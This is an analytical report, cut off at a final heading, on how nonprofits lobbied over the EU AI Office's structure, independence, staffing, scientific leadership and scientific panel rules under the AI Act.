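# Civil society advocacy on setting up the EU AI Office, 2024 to 2025

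## What is the AI Office, and what did nonprofits want it to be?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks, and developers can build them into many products. The Act attaches extra duties to the most capable models because they could cause large-scale harm, which it calls systemic risk. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act, but the Office has sole authority over general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

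Nonprofits lobbied the Commission as it set up the AI Office over 2024 and 2025. They addressed what the Office was for, who should lead it, and how independent it should be of the Commission's politics.

### A directorate inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate institution. Article 1 of its founding text, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), places it within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's digital department. A recital subjects it to that department's annual management plan. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, likewise defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission. The Office tests models, investigates and prepares the file, but the Commission takes the binding decision, including any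 decision to fine a company.

Article 3 of the January decision lists the Office's enforcement tasks, including developing methods to evaluate models, watching for unforeseen risks, collecting complaints and investigating possible infringements. Article 2 also requires the Office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" and contribute to the EU's competitiveness and growth. The decision provided no new money for either role. Officials would come from DG CONNECT's existing staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, would cover outside staff and operating costs.

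On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced the Office's internal structure, effective from 16 June. Euronews (2024) described the Office as a restructuring of an existing unit, which the law firm CMS identified as DG CONNECT's Directorate A. EUbusiness and the VPH Institute's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024) carried the Commission's description of the five units:

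- Regulation and Compliance coordinates uniform application of the Act and contributes to investigations and sanctions.
- AI Safety identifies the systemic risks of very capable models, possible mitigations, and ways to evaluate and test.
- Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development, and coordinates an initiative to get generative models into new applications.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy, tracks investment and encourages uptake.
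- AI for Societal Good runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.

The office also had two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. The Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit mainly deal with risk and the law. The other three units mostly fund, promote or coordinate, although the innovation unit also supports regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision.

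Providers' duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Office's powers to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists these powers in rising order of severity. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91). It can evaluate a model, with access that may extend to source code (Article 92). It can require a provider to change a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

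### The groups

Some of the nonprofits that tried to shape the Office work on risks from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute convened an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in 2015 and published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. The Centre for Future Generations is a think tank that also covers neurotechnology and climate intervention. During the negotiations on the Act, it argued in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* for keeping foundation models (roughly, what are now called general-purpose models) within the law's scope. The Future Society works on AI governance, and SaferAI on how developers manage risk.

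Other groups came to the Act through their work on fundamental rights, consumer protection or corporate influence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) work on rights. BEUC is the European umbrella group for consumer organisations, and Corporate Europe Observatory investigates business lobbying in Brussels. CAIDP Europe, the European arm of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, presses for AI rules that protect rights.

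These groups did not campaign as one bloc, so the Commission never faced a single nonprofit position. In August 2024, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) wrote *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, a guide for ECNL on how civil society and its funders should approach the new law. They warned about organisations with "longtermist" views, which prioritise the far future and existential threats. In their opinion, this focus drew policymakers away from harms already happening. They also advised defining "civil society" in a way that would keep such organisations off the Advisory Forum, the stakeholder body that advises the Commission.

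### From an independent agency to a better-funded directorate

The fight over formal independence mostly took place before the Office existed. During the negotiations on the Act, members of the European Parliament proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, accountable to the Parliament and to the Council, where national governments sit. PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU's AI Rulebook* noted that conservative members had previously resisted the idea of an agency.

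Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, backed the Parliament on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and called outright for "a new EU agency". They argued that without an independent body, the Act risked becoming a "paper tiger" and protection would vary from country to country. They wanted the agency to hold standing dialogues with developers and civil society, learn of developers' release plans for systems still in development, and arrange access to advanced models for vetted researchers. Support for an agency extended beyond nonprofits to DIGITAL SME, a small-business association, which made its own argument in *The case for an EU AI Agency*.

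The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Office ended up in the Commission. Groups concerned with advanced AI adapted quickly. On 30 January 2024, six days after the Commission's decision, The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged governments and the Parliament to pass the law. It listed an AI Office "within the European Commission" among the law's strengths and proposed no other design.

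By 13 March, in the Future of Life Institute's *Manifesto for the 2024-2029 European Commission* (2024), the group that had called for an agency was taking the Office's home in the Commission as given. Its requests now concerned what the Office would need in order to work there:

- salaries high enough to compete for technical experts whom industry usually hires
- leaders with a deep understanding of AI and its risks
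- secondments from industry and civil society, on the model of the UK's AI Safety Institute
- close collaboration between governance and technical staff
- secure funding, including separate money for the computing power that testing large models requires

The manifesto cites reports that the Office's budget would be €12.76 million once it was fully developed in 2025. It compares this with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for data protection in the EU's own institutions, which had €24.33 million and 89 staff in 2024, and the European Medicines Agency, which had €478.5 million and 897 staff. The medicines agency is a poor comparison, since only €34.8 million of its money came from the EU budget. The Supervisor is a more telling one, because it had nearly twice the Office's money and no frontier models to test. The institute asked the Commission to guarantee adequate funding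 until the next long-term EU budget, which covers 2028 to 2034, and then to negotiate a dedicated line for the Office in that budget. A dedicated line would give the Office a little of the protection that an agency has, because DG CONNECT would find it harder to move the money elsewhere.

Rights groups worried more about who in the Office would look after fundamental rights than about pay. In *EU AI Office*, a preliminary analysis of the May 2024 structure, CAIDP Europe welcomed the Office's timely creation but regretted the "opacity" around it and judged the result a "slight adaptation" of the old Directorate A. It wanted real consultation on each unit's work, coordination on fundamental rights across departments, and an explanation of what part the Commission's justice department, which is responsible for fundamental rights and data protection, would play. Iwańska and colleagues found that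 the Office planned to hire lawyers but did not have to have in-house expertise on fundamental rights. They proposed a regular structure for consulting civil society and rights experts.

CAIDP Europe was right about the continuity, though continuity is not obviously a fault. The Regulation and Compliance unit, in its earlier form, had developed the AI Act, so its officials knew the text better than a newly recruited agency would have. The continuity was less encouraging for anyone hoping for new technical staff or a stronger voice for rights.

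These groups campaigned for formal independence only for the national authorities. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* records that the group co-signed a letter on the subject led by BEUC. The groups could cite the Act's requirement that national authorities be independent and impartial, but the Act has no such clause for the AI Office, which is by definition part of the Commission.

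### Promotion and policing under one roof

The Centre for Future Generations asked whether a single body should promote innovation, look after safety and regulate companies, since those aims often conflict. Petropoulos and Reddel raised the question in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, which is mainly about the search for a Lead Scientific Adviser.

They did not explain how the conflict would work, but it could arise if the Office found that a promising European model posed a systemic risk. The officials who enforce the Act would have done their job well, but the finding would be a setback for colleagues responsible for uptake and competitiveness, who report to the same director. The resulting pressure might be subtle, leading to a slower investigation or a preference for guidance over a formal request.

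They suggested, only as a fallback, that the Office might have to confine itself to regulation if the Commission's internal rules made it impossible to recruit scientists from outside. A new institution would then take over the work of fostering trustworthy AI. This would be the "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had proposed in July 2024. They also described the mandate as having "progressively expanded", which is only partly right, because the January decision already contained both missions. The May announcement added units and managers for the promotional side.

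Combining these roles has some merit. Europe has few people who understand frontier models, and officials who fund research and run sandboxes learn things that an enforcer needs to know. But this argument depends on the Office having such people, which Petropoulos and Reddel doubted.

### Would a separate agency have been better?

Academic lawyers and political scientists took up the question of where to place the Office's work, which nonprofits had largely dropped. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared putting the work in a Commission department, giving it to an agency at arm's length, and dividing it between the two. The Commission had chosen the first option, in which they saw several drawbacks. DG CONNECT's management plan steers the Office's priorities and resources. EU rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold records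 to protect commercial interests, which could hide the Office's part in a decision. The Act also requires national authorities to have adequate money, staff and infrastructure, but has no equivalent provision for the Office.

They proposed considering a decentralised agency with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority or the European Medicines Agency. Such a body could issue binding decisions, subject to appeal, and would have some freedom from the Commission's political agenda. They warned that an agency could drift from EU policy, lose touch with other institutions, or cut its workload by declaring that only "pure AI" falls within its remit. To limit drift, they suggested that the Commission keep units whose work overlaps with the agency's. This makes the proposal similar to the hybrid, which they had earlier judged the most robust of the three.

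This solution differs from the one Petropoulos and Reddel suggested. An agency would still have a conflict between promotion and supervision if it took on both missions, and a Commission directorate could still answer to politicians even if it gave up promotion.

The case for independence grew stronger after 2024, for reasons that none of the nonprofit papers had stressed. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, starts with American pressure. The United States had openly demanded concessions on digital rules in return for relief from steel tariffs. Bruegel models this as a simple game in which the EU gains from enforcing its rules but would lose more in a trade war. If the United States can credibly commit to retaliating every time, the Commission does best by not enforcing. An agency that cares only about enforcement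 would still enforce the rules. Some evidence also suggests that independence helps in practice. One study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries linked formal independence to better ratings of their work, though other research found that the benefit disappeared where governments kept informal control.

Even so, Bruegel recommended an agency only for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It judged separation unsuitable for the AI Act for now, because it was unlikely to be both effective and feasible. It also conceded that there was no evidence yet that the Commission had enforced any of its digital laws wrongly. *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency* (Pavlidis, 2025) is more favourable, arguing that a stronger EU-level agency would also serve the Union's technological sovereignty.

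The Commission's best argument was that time was short. It justified its January 2024 decision by the need to start preparing as soon as possible, before the Act was adopted, and the decision took effect four weeks later, on 21 February. A new agency would have needed its own legislation, budget and director. The EU established its Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2024, and in March 2026 Bruegel still described the authority's direct supervision of financial groups as yet to begin. An AI agency on that schedule could easily not have been ready by August 2026.

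Enforcing at EU level avoids the fragmentation that slowed the EU's data protection law, which 27 national systems apply. Christoph and others credit this benefit to the Commission, but an EU agency would share it, so it is a weaker argument for choosing the Commission. The Commission's advantage over a new agency was its years of experience using enforcement powers against large companies, under competition law and then the Digital Services Act. In 2024 that experience and the head start probably outweighed the risk of political interference, which was still hypothetical. Now that trade threats are being made openly, the two options are more closely balanced.

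The Commission did not change the Office's legal form. Its January decision allowed for revision once the Act became law, but in 2026 the European Commission's *European AI Office* still described a body within the Commission that both enforces the rules and promotes AI. The Office had also gained a sixth unit, for AI in health and life science, which took it further from the regulation-only Office that Petropoulos and Reddel had suggested. The Future of Life Institute got the central EU enforcer it had wanted in 2023, but without the independence. The structural proposals of 2024 all came after the January decision, so they cannot have influenced it.

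## Did the Office get the staff and scientific leadership that nonprofits called for?

By June 2026 the AI Office employed more than 140 people, the number the Commission had announced two years earlier. Only about 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, which tests the most capable models. The Office had no Lead Scientific Adviser, the senior official who guides this testing, until August 2026.

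### Counting the staff

The published staff figures come from people with different aims, who did not all count the same thing. Kroet's *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* takes the earliest figure from minutes of a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats. Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP who helped negotiate the Act, was campaigning for a bigger Office in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). The figures for 2025 come from two news reports, Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the count that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave in June 2026 in her answer to a Polish MEP. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement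 powers on Sunday* (2026) names no source for its figure.

| Date | Staff | Who gave the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | about 100 | Commission, in minutes reported by Kroet | Planned total: 80 people from elsewhere and 20 transfers from within the Commission |
| May 2024 | 140 | Commission, reported by Euronews | Planned total, with some 80 people still to recruit |
| December 2024 | about 85 | Voss | Staff in place, about 30 of them working on the AI Act |
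| May 2025 | 100 | Kroet | Full-time positions, with 140 planned by the end of the year |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | Transformer | Staff in place, with 35 more planned by the end of the year |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | Virkkunen, reported by Pisonero Hernández | Staff in place, more than 40 of them in the AI Safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | The Next Web | Staff of the unit that evaluates the most advanced models |

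The Office grew more slowly than the May 2024 announcement implied. According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), it would be fully staffed when it began work on 16 June. But the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of the staff, so the Office probably opened with about 60.

Voss thought the shortage was worse than the total indicated. He recalled that the Commission had promised in December 2023 to add 80 staff to implement the Act. A year later, the new posts seemed to him spread across the whole Office, including its work on international coordination and AI for societal good. By his count, only about a third of the staff worked on the Act.

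The figures for June and July 2026 probably describe the same unit a few weeks apart. Virkkunen's "over 40" may include assistants, seconded staff or people who had not yet started, while the 36 may cover only those already at work. Or a few people may have left. The gap is small, and the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 in September, according to Risto Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute.

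Neither number covers everyone who enforces the rules, because the Regulation and Compliance unit also investigates companies and the Office uses external evaluators to test models. The Czech website AI Founders wrongly presented the 36 as the EU's entire enforcement team in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

### What the critics asked for

Voss wanted more than 200 staff in the Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety units alone by the end of 2025. The demand came from a politician, but nonprofits shared the worry behind it. He took the number from Virkkunen's promise that the team policing online platforms under the Digital Services Act would reach 200 by the same date. That team is a good comparison because it sits in the same department as the AI Office, recruits under the same rules and also polices large foreign companies. If the Commission thought it could find 200 people for platforms,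 its staff rules alone cannot explain why it planned so many fewer for AI.

The Commission came nowhere near Voss's target. Six months after his deadline, the whole Office was smaller than the two units he had wanted.

Nonprofits later proposed a lower staffing target with a more distant deadline. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, which studied the Office's resources, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders. This target is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because Voss's two units also work on other parts of the Act. Still, 160 people would be about four times the safety unit's current staff.

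The Future of Life Institute complained mostly about slow hiring. Uuk, its head of EU policy, told Transformer in 2025 that it was "concerning that hiring is taking so long" and that the Office needed more people to meet its legal deadlines. He said some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for an answer.

### The comparison with the UK

Critics repeatedly cited the UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, as proof that the EU could do better. Voss wrote in December 2024 that the institute had more than 150 staff, five times the number he counted as working on the AI Act. By August 2025 it had about 250, of whom about 90 were technical. The Centre for Future Generations compared budgets, and Transformer quotes its figures as €46.5 million for the Office and £100 million for the UK institute at its launch, about two and a half times as much.

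The budget comparison is rough because the £100 million was initial funding and the €46.5 million has no stated period. The €46.5 million is also far more than the €12.76 million that the Future of Life Institute had cited for the Office in 2025, so the two EU figures presumably cover different years or different costs.

Voss's five-to-one ratio overstates the UK institute's lead in technical strength, because he compared everyone at the institute with only some of the Office's staff. A fairer comparison would be between the institute's 90 technical staff and the EU's safety unit. According to Virkkunen, most of that unit's 40 or so people have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On those numbers the UK led by somewhere between two and four to one, though the EU figure is almost a year newer.

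The UK institute has no AI law to enforce. Voss and Uuk both thought this made the EU look worse in the comparison, since an enforcer needs lawyers and investigators as well as researchers. They were right about the extra work, but having no law to enforce also lets the institute put nearly all its staff into studying advanced models, while the Office has to write guidelines, handle complaints and build legal cases. Since August 2026, the Office has also been able to compel companies to hand over information, which the UK institute cannot do.

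The institute also recruits under much looser rules. It tells applicants that it can take "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles, and it pays more than the civil service normally does. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately kept it clear of much of Westminster's bureaucracy. The UK government chose these arrangements; they don't follow from the institute having no law to enforce. The EU could in principle have made similar choices, but only by changing or bending staff rules that apply well beyond the AI Office.

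Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the UK institute to the Office's safety unit, and at least two people moved from the Office to the institute in 2025.

### Why hiring was slow

In its 2024 manifesto, the Future of Life Institute asked for salaries that could compete with industry's, but the Office did not get them. Its job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax to pay, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

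The Commission has little room to offer more. A general Commission decision sets a recruit's starting pay by previous experience, with allowances for moving abroad and for families, according to a vacancy notice for a lawyer, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026). The first contract lasts one year, including nine months of probation, and renewals can extend it to six years at most. Someone leaving a secure job at an AI company would therefore take a large pay cut and lose job security.

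Contract staff must also be citizens of an EU country. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has a very small pool of AI talent, and that its most sought-after people often move to the United States or to hubs such as London and Paris. EU rules allow institutions to employ other nationals under certain conditions, but the Commission had faced a political backlash when it tried to do so in 2023. It chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition, and she withdrew after criticism from opponents including the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

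The evidence that national quotas held up hiring is weaker. Transformer reported pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, but András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any firm rule required it. His view is consistent with the European Commission's notice, which encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them. If efforts to balance nationalities slowed recruitment, they probably did so through informal preferences.

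The delays caused by the hiring procedure are easier to document. Applicants join a central EU database, sit a computer-based test, attend an interview and have a medical check. The first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, according to *The AI Office is hiring*, a job advert the Future of Life Institute posted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its website about the Act. More than eight months later, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) still described that round as "currently undergoing recruitment". The same notice opened the Office's first calls for legal and policy officers, four months after the Act entered into force. Two rounds of technical hiring in 2024 eventually produced 27 specialists.

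Pay and citizenship rules cover all EU institutions, so DG CONNECT could not change them on its own. It had more control over how early it advertised jobs and how quickly it made hiring decisions, and on those points Uuk's complaint was fair. The Office still attracted some strong candidates. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and Simon Möller joined from Google.

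### Two years without a scientific adviser

The Commission quickly chose one of its own officials to lead the Office. In April 2024, the MEPs Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) had said in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* that the director should be an international expert who deeply understood both AI technology and its governance and could withstand heavy lobbying. They also asked whether candidates would appear at public hearings in the Parliament. On 29 May, the Commission named Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997 who already ran its directorate for AI and digital industry.

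Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) noted that by mid-June only two leadership posts were empty, the Lead Scientific Adviser and the head of the AI Safety unit. These two posts mattered most for testing models. Agence Europe expected no announcement before the summer. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that the safety post would go to Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who had steered the Act through the Parliament, but he never took up the post.

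The Commission at first looked for a lead scientific adviser only among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. More than 100 days into the Office's setup, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations objected. They thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable AI scientist, and noted that such a person could earn six or seven figures in industry. They wanted the Commission to invite world-class scientists to apply.

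Their main reason was that the adviser would affect who else the Office could hire. They argued that good researchers would be reluctant to join a body without a respected scientist at its head. They pointed to the UK institute, which in under three months had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, and to its American counterpart, which made the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano its head of AI safety.

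On 25 October 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* that the Commission would now consider external candidates for lead scientific adviser because it had found nobody suitable inside the EU institutions. Petropoulos and Reddel had predicted that failure and asked for this change, but there is no evidence that their article prompted it, and the failed search is enough to explain it. Bertuzzi added that internal politics had complicated the appointment from the start.

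The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024 and said that it would prefer a European, but opening the search did not speed it up. In May 2025 a senior official told Kroet that the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but was still recruiting. The Office still had neither a scientific adviser nor a head of AI safety in July, when the Commission published the Code of Practice, the voluntary compliance guide for general-purpose models, or in August, when companies' duties took effect.

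The Office filled the post of safety unit head first, after it had been empty for 18 months. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the job had gone to Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. His background suits a unit that has to turn test results into legal cases, but he was a different sort of appointment from Christiano, and choosing him made a scientific adviser more necessary.

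The Commission named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser on 3 August 2026, the day after the Commission's enforcement powers began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he works on the verification and control of stochastic systems. Roughly, this means using mathematics to check that systems with an element of chance, such as autonomous vehicles, behave as they should.

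Abate is the outside scientist that the Centre for Future Generations had asked for, although his field is not closely related to the work of the company laboratories where Petropoulos and Reddel found their examples. He is also the European that the Commission wanted. It lists him under Italy among the experts on the scientific panel, the independent body that advises the Office. If he holds both roles at once, he advises the Office both from within and as a member of the panel.

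Because of the delay, the Office lost much of the benefit that Petropoulos and Reddel had expected. The safety unit had hired about 40 people before Abate arrived. His job may also be broader than the one the Commission advertised. The 2024 advert emphasized testing and evaluation, while the 2026 announcement put "innovation and adoption" ahead of them. The change may only reflect a press officer's phrasing, but it matches the Office's role in both promoting and regulating AI.

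### More work and uncertain money

National governments had doubts about the Office's resources from the beginning. In early 2024 Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would pay for the Office out of the Digital Europe Programme, which was meant for projects such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. According to the minutes that Kroet saw, the Commission replied that it was not counting on extra money in the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget.

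In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act that would add to the Office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office was planning that month to hire 53 more people to handle the centralised work and run a regulatory sandbox. Because these posts came with new tasks, they did little to address the complaint that the Office had too few people for its existing work.

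On 18 May 2026, five MEPs wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". The Next Web named them as Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kristian Vigenin. They came from several political groups, and Voss and van Sparrentak had questioned the choice of director two years earlier.

Under the amended Act, the Commission will give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, according to a European Parliament summary. Novelli and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the original law had no such provision. MEPs can cite the new wording in the next budget dispute, but "adequate" does not commit the Commission to any number.

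On 31 July, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. These may be largely the same posts as the roughly 40 contract jobs in the regulation and safety units that the European Commission advertised that month in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The advertised jobs were due to open during 2027, so if they are the same, the extra staff were not yet in place when enforcement began.

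The call covers much of the expertise that nonprofits had said was missing, including model evaluation, loss of control and the security of model weights. The recruitment depends on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop it. Even if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the whole Office will have about 180 people, fewer than Voss wanted in two of its units by the end of 2025.

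## Did nonprofit comments change the rules of the scientific panel?

The Commission made several changes that nonprofits had requested when it finalised the rules for the AI Office's scientific panel of up to 60 experts. It lowered the number of votes the experts need to issue a formal warning and gave the Office a deadline for dealing with one. But it loosened the rule on conflicts of interest, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had wanted to tighten. Professional bodies and national governments also had a say in the text, so it is hard to credit any single change to the nonprofits.

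### How a warning reaches the Office

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the panel as one of three advisory bodies under the AI Act. The others are the Advisory Forum and the AI Board, where national governments sit. The panel advises the Office on which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them, and it helps national authorities with their own enforcement. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

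The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. It can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Under Article 90, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, an alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a point of contact at the company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

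1. Members of the panel can start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time.
2. A simple majority of all members must approve it. On a panel of 60, that means 31 votes.
3. The panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure online system.
4. The Office has two weeks to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks run from the day it has the complete alert.
5. The Office either closes the alert or decides to use its enforcement powers, after informing the AI Board. If it uses them, three panel members advise the Commission on what to do.

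The rules make it difficult for the experts to see a company's internal documents before they vote. To ask the Office for them, the panel member leading the work, called the rapporteur, needs authorisation from a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members, and has to show that the task is impossible without the documents. The Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Even if it agrees, the regulation provides only that it "may" prepare a demand to the company.

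The panel also depends on the Commission for its organisation. The Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run its secretariat. Under Article 5, the panel recommends a chair and the Commission appoints one, although LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) reported that the choice no longer needed the Commission's endorsement. The Commission pays experts only for tasks the Office requests, so members are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Neither ICCL nor the Future of Life Institute raised these points in their comments.

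### Three texts compared

The European Commission published its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024) on 18 October 2024. The public could comment until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) made a few targeted suggestions, while the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) rewrote the draft clause by clause. The institute's web version runs the old and new wording together, as in "a qualified simple majority" in the clause on alerts, but the explanation under each clause usually makes the intended change clear.

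| Subject | Draft, October 2024 | Request, November 2024 | Regulation, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for an alert | Qualified majority | Future of Life Institute: simple majority | Simple majority of members |
| Deadline for the Office | None | ICCL: a maximum period for the panel's requests | Two weeks, for requests and alerts |
| Declarations of interest | Experts submit one when they apply | Future of Life Institute: publication within two weeks | Publication "without undue delay" |
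| Replacing a dismissed expert | Reserve list | Future of Life Institute: a new call for candidates | Reserve list, or a new call "where necessary" |
| Office's decisions on alerts and requests | No publication | Both groups: publication | No publication |
| Consulting civil society | No duty | Future of Life Institute: a duty to consult | No duty; hearings are optional |
| Trade secrets | Office takes them into account | ICCL: delete the wording | Wording kept |
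| Conflicts of interest | No "financial or other interests" in an AI provider | ICCL: any declared conflict disqualifies | No employment or relevant contract with a provider |

The change to the voting rule was probably the most valuable. The Future of Life Institute argued that a qualified majority was too high a bar because an alert only obliges the Office to look at the evidence and does not commit the Commission to anything. A high threshold would therefore do little to protect companies from unfair treatment, and it could block a real warning. If the Commission had set the bar at two thirds, a common form of qualified majority, an alert would have needed 40 votes instead of 31. Even the simple majority is quite demanding, because the regulation counts all members and not just those who vote, so an expert who does not reply in effect votes no unless the panel's own rules treat silence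 as agreement.

The Commission went further on deadlines than ICCL had asked. ICCL wanted a time limit for the panel's requests for company documents but did not suggest a length. The final regulation sets a two-week limit for those requests, for alerts, and for national authorities' requests for the panel's help. But the Office can delay the start of the two weeks by asking for more information, and the regulation does not limit how often it may ask.

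Article 68 of the Act already required the experts' declarations of interest to be published, so their publication hardly counts as a success for the nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute cited that article in support of its request. Its request added a two-week deadline, which the Commission left out.

The institute had good reason to prefer a new call over a reserve list when an expert leaves, since the list would leave out people who were too busy to apply the first time or who have since gained relevant experience. The Commission kept the list as the normal route but allowed a new call if the list is not enough. That is a sensible compromise because panel members serve only two years, and a full recruitment round could take up much of the remaining term.

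### Decisions that stay private

Both groups wanted the public to know what the Office did with the panel's work. ICCL asked for a web page listing each decision to grant or refuse a request, with reasons. The Future of Life Institute asked for a public summary of every decision on an alert, and for the alerts themselves to be published without the names of the model and company.

The Commission accepted none of this. When the Office refuses a request for documents, it must give the panel its reasons and report regularly to the AI Board. The regulation has no equivalent duty for alerts, so the Office can close an alert approved by 31 experts without giving reasons to the public or, as far as the regulation goes, to the panel. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it can withhold anything that would reveal trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests".

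Some secrecy may be justified, because a public alert could reveal a weakness in a model to attackers before the company had fixed it, or damage a company over a mistaken suspicion. Removing names, as the institute proposed, would have partly addressed this concern, though readers could often have guessed which model the experts meant. Publishing a summary some months after the Office's decision would have been less risky, and neither model security nor trade secret protection obviously rules it out.

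ICCL also wanted to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on access to documents. It argued that EU law already binds panel members to professional secrecy, so the Office had no need to weigh a company's confidentiality again before giving them access. The Commission kept the references. The Office considers trade secrets when it decides on a request, and then requires the rapporteur to describe how the panel will keep the documents safe.

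The Future of Life Institute wanted the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry whenever it prepared an opinion or an alert. Under the final rules, the panel "may" hold a hearing if at least three members ask for one. A duty to consult would have suited slow work on evaluation methods better than alerts. Consulting before an alert would have delayed urgent warnings, which the institute itself wanted to speed up, and could have tipped off the company concerned.

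The institute seems to have lost on nationality as well. It argued that one guaranteed seat for each EU and EFTA country would leave 29 seats open to experts from anywhere, while Europeans would still hold a simple majority. That is incompatible with the final regulation, which requires at least four fifths of the members to come from the EU or the European Economic Area (EEA). On a panel of 60, that rule reserves 48 seats and leaves 12 for everyone else. The institute also slightly miscounted the guaranteed seats, apparently by including Switzerland, which belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA and so has no guaranteed seat. Without Switzerland there are 30, one short of a majority.

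### Conflicts of interest

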